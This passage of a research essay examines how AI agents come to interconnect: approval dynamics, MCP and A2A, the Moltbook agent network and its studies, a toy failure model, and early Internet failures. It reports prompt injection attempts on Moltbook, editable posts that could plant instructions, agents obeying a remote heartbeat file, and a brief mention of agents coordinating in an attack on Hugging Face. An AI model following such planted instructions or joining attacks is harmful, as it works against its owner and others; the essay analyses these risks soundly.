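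Approvals can still produce fast growth in links once the software is in place. Imagine 10,000 compatible companies that each want to trade with four others, which makes 20,000 pairs. A link needs approval on both sides. If 10% of companies have approved outside agents, and they are spread evenly, about 1% of the pairs can connect, or 200. If 30% have approved, 9% can, or 1,800. Approvals have tripled, but links have grown ninefold. In the same way, if the share of companies that approve doubles every year, links double every six months. (Partners often approve together, which would give more links at the start and slower growth afterwards.)

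This pattern doesn't apply to a consumer's assistant on a shopping site that can't or doesn't block it. The user's decision is enough, so links grow only in proportion to the number of users. But they can start much sooner because no second company has to approve.

### Rival standards and plain services

Competition between standards currently seems to do little to hold back interconnection. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and a year later A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. A change of version can still stop old software from working with new. The systems agents use to find each other remain more divided, and the Linux Foundation lists the consolidation of registry efforts among A2A's future tasks. More than 60 organisations support the Agent Payments Protocol, an extension that carries a buyer's authorisation. If the same few platforms adopt a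 common registry and a payment method, their customers could gain both through updates.

Some developers have less use for A2A because they don't need an agent at the other end. A buyer's agent ordering 2,000 valves needs the stock, the price and a way to order. A database and an order form can provide all three at low cost and give the same answer each time, while a second language model adds expense and another chance of error. The search service behind specification.website's Agent Card is already a simple service of this kind.

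This reduces the number of agents that talk to one another, but it gives limited protection against interaction failures, because buyers' agents can still influence each other through a shared stock list. Having an agent at both ends seems most useful when the job involves negotiation or can't be fully described in advance, such as designing a custom valve.

### Which brakes could one update remove?

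The answer depends mostly on whether the company that makes the update also controls the thing that blocks the link.

| Brake | Who can remove it | Could one step do it for many agents? |
|---|---|---|
| No protocol support | The maker of the assistant or platform | Yes |
| Connection off by default, or frequent prompts | The same company, unless a customer's administrator has fixed the setting | Yes |
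| Rival standards | The platforms, by supporting several or translating between them | Mostly |
| Android features reserved for Gemini | Google, under the EU deadline | Yes, for certified assistants that users install |
| Login at the other end | Each service and its account holders | Usually not |
| A platform that refuses agents | The platform, or a court | Yes, but only for that platform |
| Purchasing rules, contracts and liability | The companies on both sides | Not by a software update |
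| No need for a second agent | Each supplier | No |

The barriers that an update could remove are mostly technical, and companies have already removed several of them. The remaining ones hold back business links more than consumer links, because a business link usually needs two organisations to agree. Compatible agents can therefore accumulate for years while few of them trade, then connect quickly once companies change their rules. Download counts would change little at that moment, because the software would already be installed.

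A single contract can also cover many parties. Amazon's Conditions of Use apply to all its customers, so Amazon could change one clause and admit every agent that identifies itself. A marketplace for industrial parts could do the same for the valve trade by writing spending limits and liability into the terms that all its members accept. Companies would still have to join and choose to use agents, but they wouldn't need a separate agreement with each partner.

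## Can agents interconnect suddenly without an agent protocol?

At the end of January 2026, thousands of AI agents with different owners began exchanging messages on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The agents didn't need MCP or A2A to join, and their owners signed no contracts with each other. Moltbook led Jack Clark to predict unusually fast change.

### How agents joined Moltbook

Moltbook developed around OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes both. OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Owners extend it with skills, which are files of written instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. It also has a scheduler, called the heartbeat, that wakes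 the agent at intervals to work through a checklist.

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January. It looks like the discussion site Reddit, except that agents write the posts and comments while people are only supposed to watch. Two days later the programmer Simon Willison copied out the joining instructions in a blog post, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026). Joining went like this:

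1. The owner sent the agent a link to a file on Moltbook's website, `skill.md`.
2. The agent downloaded that file and three others with ordinary web requests.
3. Using the commands in the file, the agent registered an account and sent its owner a link to claim it.
4. The owner confirmed the claim with a post on X.
5. The agent added an item to its heartbeat checklist: if at least four hours have passed, fetch `heartbeat.md` from Moltbook and follow it.

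*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site shortened the interval to 30 minutes on 5 February, after the surge in sign-ups.

These steps don't use either protocol's discovery methods. The agent never asks an MCP server for its list of tools, fetches an Agent Card or searches a registry. Its owner supplies the address, and the agent follows a page of instructions in English with some sample commands. The Passau team mentions MCP in its paper only as an example of what the agents talked about.

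Moltbook did have a common interface, since every agent sent the same commands to the same site, and OpenClaw's skills follow a convention from Anthropic. But a language model could learn that interface by reading one page, so no other company had to adopt anything first. Most of the obstacles described in the previous section were also absent. Owners could connect an agent on their own, without a contract or a security review, and the agent had an audience immediately.

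### How many agents were there?

Moltbook's home page showed 32,912 agents when Willison wrote about it on 30 January. By 2 February the site was reporting more than 1.5 million sign-ups, about 45 times as many.

That second number is very weak evidence about agents. The cloud security company Wiz got into the site's database and found about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 accounts. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site didn't limit registrations or check that an account belonged to an AI, and that a person could post as an "agent" with a simple web request. Weidener and colleagues add that a researcher showed how one agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. Fortune (2026) quoted Gal Nagli of Wiz calling the site "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

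Probably few owners had close to the average of 88 agent accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles by 9 March, and all but eight had exactly one agent. They conclude that there were no bot farms. The average of 88 and the one-agent finding can both be right if most owners claimed a single agent while a few scripts created huge numbers of agent accounts that nobody claimed. The number of owners could also have grown in the five weeks between the two counts. Still, 71% of the linked X accounts had a default picture and no biography, so some people may have held several X accounts.

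Registered accounts still far outnumber claimed ones. On 1 October the site listed 2.92 million registered agents and had verified 214,000 of them as linked to a person, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the number covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Agents shown on the home page | 32,912 |
| About 1 February | Human owners in the database | About 17,000 |
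| 2 February | Sign-ups claimed by the site | Over 1.5 million |
| 11 February | Accounts active on the busiest day | 33,790 |
| 27 January to 9 March | Accounts that posted or commented | 120,852 |
| 1 October | Registered accounts | 2.92 million |
| 1 October | Accounts linked to a person | 214,000 |

The rows on activity are the most useful. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the number of accounts active each day rose from roughly 200 in late January to more than 15,000 in early February. After correcting for empty registrations, the jump involved tens of thousands of accounts instead of 1.5 million, but the number active each day still grew about 75-fold within days.

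### Did the agents interact?

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) mapped the first twelve days in *Let There Be Claws*. They collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from 15,083 accounts, and linked two accounts if one had commented on the other's post. The resulting network has 14,067 accounts and 108,512 links, or about 15 links per account. This is well past the threshold for a random network, where a giant component appears at an average of one link. By this measure, the agents had formed one large connected network within those twelve days.

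Most of these links were very weak, and only 1% ran in both directions. Nearly half of the accounts (46%) acted only once, and the median account was active for less than two and a half minutes.

The sample is also incomplete. Price and colleagues could collect at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments, so they missed part of the busiest discussions. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who recorded 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, saw 2.2 million comments on one day in early February alone. Their larger sample gives a similar picture:

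- About 60% of posts received no comment.
- Where there were comments, 86% of threads never got as far as a reply to a reply or even a reply to a comment.
- 91% of authors didn't comment again under their own post.
- 3.3% of links ran both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.
- Of the accounts that had acted at least five times, 93% had gone quiet two days before the study ended.

Much of the traffic didn't really come from agents. The busiest account still active at the end had performed 58,995 actions, a median of 0.012 seconds apart. A language model can't read a post and write an answer in that time, so a script almost certainly ran the account. Automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens made up 64% of the posts in the largest forum, or about 40% of all posts on the site.

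*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) draws a more favorable conclusion from an even larger dataset, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents. It finds that activity and popularity on Moltbook follow many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities, with a few accounts and posts attracting most of the attention. This is compatible with the Passau results. A handful of spam scripts can also produce very unequal activity, so the pattern isn't evidence of conversation.

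Whether one-way links matter depends on the kind of failure. The runaway valve order needs a path back, because each agent has to react to the other. Moltbook offered few such paths. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) studied a small sample of 3,050 posts. It reports that agents were only 3.44 steps apart on average and concludes that information could travel quickly between any two of them. But that average can only include pairs that have a path between them. The paper's other figures imply a network of about 380 agents, split into 366 groups within which every agent could reach every other by following the links in their direction, so almost every agent was in a group of its own. A fuller sample might join some of these groups, since the missing comments could supply the return paths.

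An agent can read a harmful instruction in a post and obey it without ever commenting, and none of these studies could observe what agents read. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found language that could prompt an action in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. Their test was broad, since one word such as "run" or "should" was enough, and they could not tell whether any agent carried out an instruction. Weidener and colleagues cite an early count of 506 prompt injection attacks in the first 72 hours. Prompt injection is text written to make an AI system that reads it follow the writer's orders. These numbers show that people or agents tried to influence other agents, but not how often they succeeded.

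### One website's hold over many agents

The link from Moltbook itself to the agents is easier to observe. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to find six dates when the instructions changed, and compared activity before and after. On 8 February the site limited what new accounts could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March it rewrote the heartbeat file, adding an instruction not to post just because time had passed, and posts per day fell by 48%.

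The first of these results may only show that Moltbook's server enforced a limit. The second is better evidence that agents followed the file, though it is based on just four days of data after the change, and the site changed several instructions at once. General advice had much less effect. The files had long encouraged agents to upvote good contributions, but upvotes on comments rose only slightly even after the site made upvoting a step in the checklist.

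The schedule didn't determine all the activity either. Weidener and colleagues cite a study by Eziz that found no reliable sign of the original four-hour rhythm in the posts. Owners' requests and scripts probably account for much of the remaining activity.

The previous section described how an agent's maker could change thousands of copies with one update. Moltbook, a website that had no part in making the agents, could do something similar because the agents' owners had told them to fetch and follow its file. Willison warned on 30 January about what could happen if the site's owner turned malicious or someone broke into the site.

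Moltbook would have been easy to break into. Schlicht had said that AI wrote all of the site's code, and Wiz found a database key in the code sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database has proper access rules, but Moltbook's database lacked them. Anyone could read the login tokens of 1.5 million accounts, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. Outsiders could also edit posts, which Wiz proved by changing one, so an attacker could have planted instructions in a popular post for agents to read.

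Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. The site closed the main tables within an hour and a half, but Wiz kept finding more gaps, including one that allowed posts to be edited. The last fix came at 01:00 on 1 February, just under three hours after the report. The database may have been open for the three days before the report, while the site was growing fastest. Wiz doesn't report any misuse by others.

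This was an ordinary security mistake that a review of the website alone would have caught. It wasn't an interaction failure in the sense used here, although it could have started one if agents had passed planted instructions on to each other. The quick repair depended on one team controlling the database. If the agents had connected directly to each other, there would have been no single place to fix it.

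### Many owners, few developers

OpenClaw works with Anthropic's Claude, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, and models that run on the owner's computer. The number of Moltbook agents that used each model is unknown. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents named a model in their profile, and 89% of that group named Claude. These self-descriptions come from perhaps 1,600 agents and are a weak basis for estimating what the other 98.5% used.

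There were far fewer developers than accounts. Two OpenClaw agents running the same model differ mainly in their skills and their owners' instructions, so Steinberger could have tested copies of his own software together before anyone joined Moltbook. He couldn't have tested every combination of skills, because the OpenClaw community had published more than 5,700 by February. Moltbook is therefore a strong example of agents with different owners connecting suddenly, but a weaker example of this happening between agents from different developers. Heavy reliance on a few models would also be dangerous, because a post that fools one agent may fool many others running the same model.

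In the four stages of connection, the agents on Moltbook moved from compatible to connected within days. There is no sign that any business came to depend on their exchange.

Meta bought the site in March. Exame analysed 24,538 posts and 74,599 comments collected on 1 October. It found that ten accounts had written 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, compared with 6% in the early phase. Posts about consciousness had become rare, and more posts dealt with the practical work of running agents. The number of registered accounts had almost doubled since February, so counting accounts would not have shown how far the activity had narrowed.

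### Can agents translate between any interfaces?

Moltbook wrote instructions for agents. Many other sites don't, but agents may be able to use those sites anyway. Marro and Torr (2026) argue this in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, which first appeared in June 2025. They expect "universal interoperability", in which any two digital services can exchange data through adapters that AI creates.

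Marro and Torr argue that services don't connect today because connectors are expensive to write and maintain, and because large platforms prefer to keep their users locked in. Language models address the first problem by reading the documentation of two services, matching their data fields and writing the code that converts one format to the other. That code can run again without the model. Where a platform refuses to offer a programming interface, an agent can open its website and click through the pages as a customer would. Marro and Torr conclude that a platform can't shut out agents without also shutting out people, which makes interoperability "effectively unavoidable".

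As evidence, they cite WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites. The success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. They also list six companies that have released browser-using agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon.

If they are right, agents could spread without the critical mass of companies that a protocol needed in the adoption model from the section on network effects. The protocol needed it because the first adopter had nobody to deal with. An agent that can use ordinary websites has partners from the first day. If it can deal with 80% of companies that way, and adopting it costs 0.16 as in the earlier examples, 80% of companies would want one immediately.

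Most of those links would connect an agent to a website, where agents can still affect one another through shared stock and prices. But agents can also communicate with each other through channels that people already use. Willison mentions an OpenClaw agent that bought its owner a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. If a dealer had also used an agent to answer its email, two agents from different developers would have been bargaining with each other, perhaps without the buyer or the dealer knowing.

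### What translation costs

Marro and Torr concede that working through a website is less efficient than calling a programming interface. They also accept several larger costs:

- **Errors.** A model can match the wrong fields or leave one out, and corrupt data without anyone noticing. A small change to a web page can break a link in ways that are hard to trace.
- **Maintenance.** Every prompt and every generated adapter becomes software that somebody has to look after. When a model or a service changes, failures can spread through the adapters that depend on it.
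- **Security.** A malicious page can trick an agent into revealing passwords or taking actions its owner didn't want.
- **Law.** Many sites prohibit automated access in their terms of service.
- **New lock-in.** The companies that make the most popular agents could gain the power that platforms hold now.

The errors matter most for the question of sudden interconnection. When two companies use A2A, each has at least published what it offers and in what format. With improvised adapters, a buyer's agent may depend on the layout of a supplier's order form without the supplier knowing. The supplier can then break the link by moving a button, and it wouldn't know to warn the buyer first.

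For these reasons, Marro and Torr say that interoperability still requires open protocols through which agents can find each other, delegate work and share data securely. They name A2A and MCP as the leading candidates. They also want signed documents that set out what each agent may do, and a way to stop an agent or reverse its actions. They claim that agents will connect whether or not these protocols and safeguards are ready, so work on them should start early.

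### Can a website keep agents out?

The word "unavoidable" is the weakest part of the argument. WebArena's websites don't try to stop agents, but real websites often do. Marro and Torr themselves mention a Cloudflare product that leads suspected AI visitors through decoy pages full of nonsense. Amazon's blocking of Meta's assistant, described in the previous section, shows that a large platform can turn away a well-known agent overnight.

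Meta does the same on its own sites. In October 2026 the Instagram page of the No Kings protest movement went offline for about 90 minutes. According to Garbage Day's *Meta just accidentally confirmed it's blocking Claude*, Meta's head of communications said its systems had flagged the account by mistake after detecting a Claude tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. A spokesperson for the movement disputed this, saying they had posted only a few times that day. The newsletter also lists Delta, JP Morgan and Charles Schwab among the companies trying to keep agents out.

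Meta says the speed and volume of the requests revealed the tool. An agent that browses as slowly as a person would be harder to detect, so blocking probably works better against mass data collection than against a single purchase. Blocking still makes a link less dependable. The pump manufacturer might let an agent compare prices on a site that could block the agent at any time, but it would be unwise to make its assembly line depend on such a site.

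Meta also offers MCP servers for advertising, developer tools and WhatsApp Business, which supposedly work with Claude. A company can therefore close its website to agents while letting them connect through a protocol on the company's terms. In such cases, the protocol matters because it comes with permission, even if the agent doesn't technically need it.

### What do protocol counts miss?

Moltbook shows that agents can connect suddenly without a shared protocol, although one can help. Joining the site added no server to the MCP registry and no Agent Card to the 310 that researchers found on the web. Somebody who watched only those two counts in the first week of February would not have known that the agents had connected.

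Protocol counts are likely to understate connections most for consumer agents, whose owners can connect them on their own and can tolerate links that sometimes break. The counts should track business links more closely, because companies have more reason to wait for an official interface.

Other measures could fill part of the gap. Moltbook could have counted how many separate agents fetched its heartbeat file each day, which would have measured its reach better than the sign-up total did. Shops could publish the share of their orders that come from agents, or at least from agents that identify themselves. The makers of the most popular agents could report how many of them regularly take instructions from the same outside address, because that number can rise from zero to thousands in a week without any software change.

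## How widespread is interconnection when the first failure arrives?

Moltbook's agents connected within days. How large a network is when its first failure arrives depends on both the speed of connection and how often links fail. The small model below combines the two. It is an unpublished illustration made up for this question, and its numbers aren't estimates for real agents.

### A model of the first failure

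Let L0 be the number of links at the start and g their growth rate. After t years there are L(t) = L0 exp(gt) links. Each link fails at a constant rate h, independently of the others. If h is 1 per 10,000 link-years, 10,000 pairs of companies that trade for a year will have, on average, one runaway valve order among them.

The network's total experience after t years, in link-years, is the area under the growth curve:

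A(t) = L0 (exp(gt) − 1)/g = (L(t) − L0)/g

Rearranging gives L(t) = L0 + g × A(t). The chance of getting through A link-years without a failure is exp(−hA), which means that the first failure comes after 1/h link-years on average. The expected number of links at that moment is therefore:

L0 + g/h

Suppose people then need r years to detect and repair the fault, while the network keeps growing. It grows by a further factor of exp(gr), so at the time of repair the expected number of links is:

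(L0 + g/h) exp(gr)

The table starts with 100 links, a failure rate of 1 per 10,000 link-years and a repair time of half a year.

| | Links double about once a year (g = 0.7) | Links double about every three months (g = 2.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average links at the first failure | 7,100 | 28,100 |
| Time to reach that size | 6.1 years | 2.0 years |
| Average links at repair | 10,100 | 114,000 |
| Average number of further failures before repair | 0.4 | 3.1 |

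A network that grows four times as fast is about four times as large at the first failure and about eleven times as large at repair. It is larger at the first failure because it has accumulated less operating time at any given size. By the time it has 10,000 links, it has accumulated only about 3,500 link-years, compared with about 14,000 for the slower network. The difference is greater at repair because the faster network also grows more while the repair is under way.

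The last row hardly depends on h because a rarer fault first appears in a larger network, which has more links on which it can happen again. As long as g/h is much larger than L0, the average number of further failures is close to exp(gr) − 1.

The number of links at the first failure varies widely around these averages. In the faster network, the first failure has a one-in-ten chance of coming before 3,100 links and a one-in-ten chance of coming after 64,500.

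Whether the model's number of links at the first failure counts as "widespread" depends on how large the network could become. If 50 million pairs of companies will eventually trade through agents, a failure at 28,100 links is a very early warning. If only 20,000 pairs ever want to trade this way, and growth stops when they have all connected, the slower network has a 6% chance of reaching full size without a failure, and the faster one has a 49% chance.

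### Where the model misleads

**Common faults.** If the runaway valve order happens once every ten link-years, it first happens when the slower network has an average of 107 links and the faster one has 128. Half a year later, the faster network still has only about 520 links. Fast growth therefore doesn't prevent early warnings when the fault is common. A real network has many possible faults, each with its own h, and the common ones appear first. The claim that the first failures arrive only when connection is widespread is wrong for common faults, though it may be right for rare ones.

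If people recognise only one failure in ten, about nine failures go unnoticed before the first is recognised, and by then the faster network has an average of 280,100 links. The network can therefore grow very large before anyone knows that a quiet failure, such as tacit collusion between pricing agents, needs fixing.

**Changing failure rates.** The yearly failure rate per link, h, may fall as the network grows if developers learn to build safer agents. If h halves every year while the number of links doubles, the number of failures per year stays the same. But h can also jump after a model update, or if companies raise their agents' spending limits or remove a confirmation step. Suppose a network of 100,000 links has one failure per million link-years, or one every ten years. A model update that makes failures a hundred times as likely on every link would produce ten a year, and no one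 could have predicted this from the earlier failure record.

An update can also cause the same failure on thousands of links at once. The model assumes that links fail independently, so it can't represent this.

### Failures that need a large network

The model assumes that any link can fail, however small the network is. The valve loop fits this assumption because it is a pairwise failure, meaning it needs only two agents. Other failures are scale-dependent, meaning they can't happen until the network reaches a certain size or load.

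Suppose a valve supplier's server can answer 1,000 requests a minute. Each buyer's agent sends two requests a minute and resends any request not answered within ten seconds. The server can keep up with 400 agents, which send 800 requests a minute, but it falls behind with 600, which send 1,200. The agents then resend their unanswered requests, which adds to the load and leaves more requests unanswered. Resending is sensible for each agent individually, but together the agents can keep the server overloaded.

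Here the first failure comes at about 500 agents however fast the network grows, because the server's capacity sets the threshold. But the faster the network grows, the more agents are connected by the time the failure is repaired. If the repair takes half a year, the network reaches about 700 agents if it doubles every year and about 2,000 if it doubles every three months.

Cascades also have a threshold. They spread widely only when each affected agent passes the disturbance to more than one other agent on average.

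Developers need different tests for the two kinds of failure. They need about 30,000 link-years of trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a pairwise failure that happens once in 10,000 link-years. The pairs don't have to be connected to one another, and simulated agents can trade much faster than real ones. If a computer can simulate a year of trading between two agents in an hour, 1,000 computers could finish the trials in 30 hours. But tests of isolated pairs could run for ten million link-years without overloading the supplier's server, so they could miss that kind of failure.

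The early Internet had failures of both kinds, and engineers wrote about them at the time.

### 1980: a network-wide collapse with about 200 hosts

The Internet grew out of the ARPANET, a research network that the US Department of Defense began installing in 1969. Its switching computers, called IMPs, carried messages between hosts, the computers people used. On 27 October 1980, almost no IMP could communicate reliably with any other for several hours. Rosen (1981) traced the cause in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* for Bolt Beranek and Newman, which ran the network's control centre.

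Each IMP regularly sent out an update on the state of its lines. It numbered its updates from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0. Because the numbers wrapped around, an IMP treated an update as later if its number was up to 32 steps ahead of the last one from the same source. It passed each later update to all its neighbours.

According to Rosen, faulty hardware dropped bits from a stored number and turned a single update, number 44, into three, numbered 44, 40 and 8. By the rule, 44 was later than 40, and 40 was later than 8 by exactly 32 steps. But 8 also counted as later than 44, because the numbering could have started again in between. Every IMP kept accepting the three updates in turn and passing them on, which used up most of its memory and processing time.

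Engineers restarted some of the IMPs, which worked well until they rejoined the network and received the bad updates from their neighbours again. Within an hour, the engineers found a remedy, which was to make every IMP ignore updates from the one where the trouble had started. Sending out this change took hours instead of the usual minutes, because the control centre could reach most IMPs only through the failed network.

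*Internet Growth (1981-1991)* (Lottor, 1992) lists 213 hosts in August 1981, its earliest count. The ARPANET therefore had only about 200 hosts when it collapsed, which is evidence against the idea that serious failures happen only after connection becomes widespread.

The collapse had features of both kinds of failure. A handful of IMPs could have passed the three updates around in a circle, so a small trial could have revealed the fault, but only if someone had thought to corrupt the numbers in that way. The damage also grew with the network, since every IMP that joined received the bad updates. For such failures, the expected harm per year can rise roughly with the square of the network's size, because a larger network fails more often and each failure does more damage.

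It was also the first problem of its type in the year and a half that routing method had been running. It was easier to repair than a fault between strangers' agents would be, because one company could change the software on every IMP.

### 1983: a sudden switch without a sudden collapse

The hosts originally communicated through the NCP protocol. *NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (Postel, 1981) set 1 January 1983 as the deadline for replacing it with TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that the Internet still uses. Until then, a few relay hosts that supported both would pass messages between the old system and the new one.

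Many hosts switched to TCP late. Smallberg (1982), in *Who Talks TCP?*, tried to contact every listed host on 7 December, and 83 of 315 (26%) accepted a remote login over TCP. In Smallberg's survey of 22 February 1983, 190 of 325 (58%) did.

In December 1982, only 49% of the hosts listed as accepting TCP logins actually did. The figure was 71% in Smallberg's survey of 11 January 1983 and 77% in February. In *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, a 2009 question to a mailing list on Internet history, Bärwolff read the plan and the surveys as showing a change that lasted from early 1982 to mid-1983 instead of a single day. That fits the surveys, but the change was still fast.

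By then, early users had found several faults that two hosts are enough to reveal. In his plan, Postel lists TCP software that didn't check for damaged data, didn't put packets back in order or didn't report errors properly, and he tells developers not to take these shortcuts. This is to be expected of pairwise failures, which people can find while a network is small.

Much of the TCP software also responded badly to congestion, and the deadline for the switch put that software on a large share of the hosts within months. But the first collapse that engineers blamed on this fault came almost four years later.

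The switch is an imperfect precedent for agents because it mostly changed the protocol on links that already existed. But it shows that a fault can spread through rapid adoption and still cause little trouble until the load grows.

### 1986: congestion collapse

A TCP sender waits for the receiver to acknowledge each packet of data and resends the packet if no acknowledgement arrives in time. This is the right response to a lost packet, but when the network is merely slow, it adds a second copy of a packet that is still on its way. The extra copies slow the network further, so senders resend even more packets.

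*Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (Nagle, January 1984) described this process and called it congestion collapse. Nagle worked at Ford Aerospace, which with its parent company ran a private network joining four sites in Michigan, California and England. Its long-distance lines were heavily loaded at busy times. Engineers deliberately drove the network into collapse and found that the collapsed state was stable. Every packet crossed the network several times, and useful traffic fell to a small fraction of normal.

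The ARPANET rarely had this problem because it had much more capacity than it needed. Nagle warned that networks with different properties were now joining it, so engineers could no longer count on spare capacity. Adding memory to the switching computers would only delay the collapse and make it worse, because the queues would grow longer.

Despite the warning, the Internet had the first of a series of collapses in October 1986, according to Jacobson (1988), *Congestion Avoidance and Control*. The data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40.

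Jacobson's analysis shows why the fault had stayed hidden. The TCP standard's suggested timer for resending packets could adapt only to loads of up to about 30% of capacity. Above that, senders began to resend packets that were only late. On a lightly used network, two hosts with this timer could have exchanged data for years without a problem.

The central remedy, called slow-start, makes a sender begin with one packet and speed up as acknowledgements arrive. Adding it took one new variable and three lines of code. Jacobson described it at an engineering meeting in February 1987, four months after the first collapse. By the time the paper appeared in August 1988, Jacobson and Michael Karels had put seven new algorithms into the version of TCP that Berkeley distributed.

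But a fix in one distribution doesn't reach every host. In the November 1988 revision of *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson and Karels still found that gateways, the computers that join networks, commonly dropped 10% of their packets because they had run out of memory. They blamed much of the trouble on implementations of the protocols rather than the protocols themselves, because the obvious ways to write the software could produce exactly the wrong response to congestion.

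Lottor counted 5,089 hosts in November 1986 and 56,000 in October 1988, an increase of about elevenfold while the repair was still incomplete. The real growth was probably smaller, because Lottor's program couldn't collect complete data until around 1988. This is still the closest historical match to abrupt interconnection, because the fault came from interactions among many developers' programs and the network grew several times over between the first collapse and a thorough repair.

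In Nagle's experiment, four sites were enough to reveal a scale-dependent failure because their lines were so heavily loaded. Developers of purchasing agents could do something similar by giving a test supplier a very slow server, so that 20 agents overload it as 600 would overload the real one. This works only for thresholds that depend on load. A failure that needs thousands of different agents, or long chains of companies, is harder to reproduce in a small test. The developers also have to suspect the problem before they can design the test.

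### 1988: the worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, somebody released a program that spread by itself. Spafford explains in *The Internet Worm* that it gathered information about each computer's users and network and used software flaws to break into other computers. Each new copy then did the same. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, says the program infected up to 6,000 computers within hours and disrupted most major US research centres.

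GAO estimated that the Internet had over 60,000 computers, so the worm reached at most about 10% of them. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It did no permanent damage, though GAO concluded that with a few changes to its program it could have done a great deal.

Testing a single computer could have revealed each flaw, so the worm wasn't the kind of interaction failure that emerges from harmless parts. But the size of the outbreak depended on the network, since the same program could have infected at most ten computers if only ten had been connected.

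The failure also spread so fast that a repair begun after the first infection would have come too late. The host count nearly tripled over the following year, but even at that rate the network grew by less than 1% in two days. Slow growth in links gives little protection against a failure that can cross all the existing links overnight. Fixing the flaws was a longer task than the cleanup, and GAO identified problems in developing, distributing and installing software fixes, as well as the lack of a central point for dealing with security.

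### What does the sequence support?

| Failure | Nearest host count | Share of the January 1992 count | Could a small trial have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET collapse, October 1980 | 213 (August 1981) | 0.03% | Yes, with the right hardware fault |
| Congestion collapse, October 1986 | 5,089 (November 1986) | 0.7% | Only under heavy load |
| Worm, November 1988 | 56,000 (October 1988) | 8% | The flaws, but not the scale of the outbreak |

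The network had at least 727,000 hosts by January 1992, so all three failures came early in its growth to that size. But to an engineer in 1986, a network that had grown from about 200 hosts to 5,000 in five years probably didn't look small. Whether a failure counts as an early or late warning depends on how much the network grows afterwards.

The first serious failure can come before connection is widespread. The ARPANET had one when it had about 200 hosts, and Nagle's team produced another in a network of four sites. The history still supports a weaker version of the timing claim, because a load-dependent fault stayed mostly hidden on the main network for years after adoption, and the network then grew a lot before engineers had finished the repairs.

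It also shows that people may learn little about later failures from an early one. After 1980 the engineers changed the numbering rule so that an update exactly 32 steps ahead no longer counted as later. That change would not have helped with TCP's timers. Rosen argued that even careful design would leave some cases uncovered, and he wanted a more general safeguard, an alarm for any process using too much of an IMP's capacity. General safeguards like this matter more for agents if their first failures are common pairwise ones, because fixing those won't prepare anyone for rare or scale-dependent failures.

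The rising host counts in the table are much weaker evidence than they look. In a growing network, any three failures listed by date will show rising counts, whatever caused them. The table also lists only failures that became famous because they affected many people, and leaves out small ones that a few engineers fixed quickly. If there were many small failures, early warnings were more common than the table suggests.

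The number of Internet hosts doubled about every eleven months between 1981 and 1992, close to the slower case in the model, but agents could connect much faster. In the 1980s, a government department could set a deadline for changing protocols, whereas nobody has that authority over every company's agents. However, software companies can now send out a repair in hours, which could make r much shorter than it was then. The number of hosts is also only a rough substitute for the number of links, since two networks with the same number of hosts can have very different numbers of connections.

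Even a perfect match would be weak evidence, because it would rest on a single first failure. Suppose the model is exactly right and a network that started with very few links has its first failure at 5,000. The 95% confidence interval for the true average, g/h, would run from about 1,400 links to about 200,000.

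## Which failures between connected agents have been seen, and how fast were they repaired?

Companies and researchers have described several failures of MCP connections, though not always with the times people took to detect and repair them:

| When | What failed | Harm | Time to detection | Time from detection to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to June 2025 | Asana's MCP server | Possible exposure of data from about 1,000 customers | 34 days | Offline within about a day, back in service after 13 days |
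| 4 September 2025 | Claude's MCP connections | Tools unavailable | Not given | 55 minutes |
| 2 October 2025 | Claude's MCP connections | Tools unavailable | Not given | 44 minutes |
| 22 October 2025 | Claude's MCP connections | Errors | Not given | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 18 November 2025 | A Cloudflare service behind Asana's MCP server | Errors for about 100 users | Not given | 3 hours for the whole outage |
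| 26 March 2026 | Claude's MCP calls | Errors | Not given | 16 minutes |
| No date given | An unofficial MCP server for Postmark | Emails copied to an outsider | Not given | Not given |

These are all agent-to-tool failures, in which an agent loses a tool or the tool does damage. A failure between two developers' agents would probably take longer to repair, because neither company can see both sides of it. The times in the table therefore likely underestimate how long it would take to repair something like the runaway valve order.

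In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had coordinated during a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but those agents all came from one developer.

### Asana's month-long exposure

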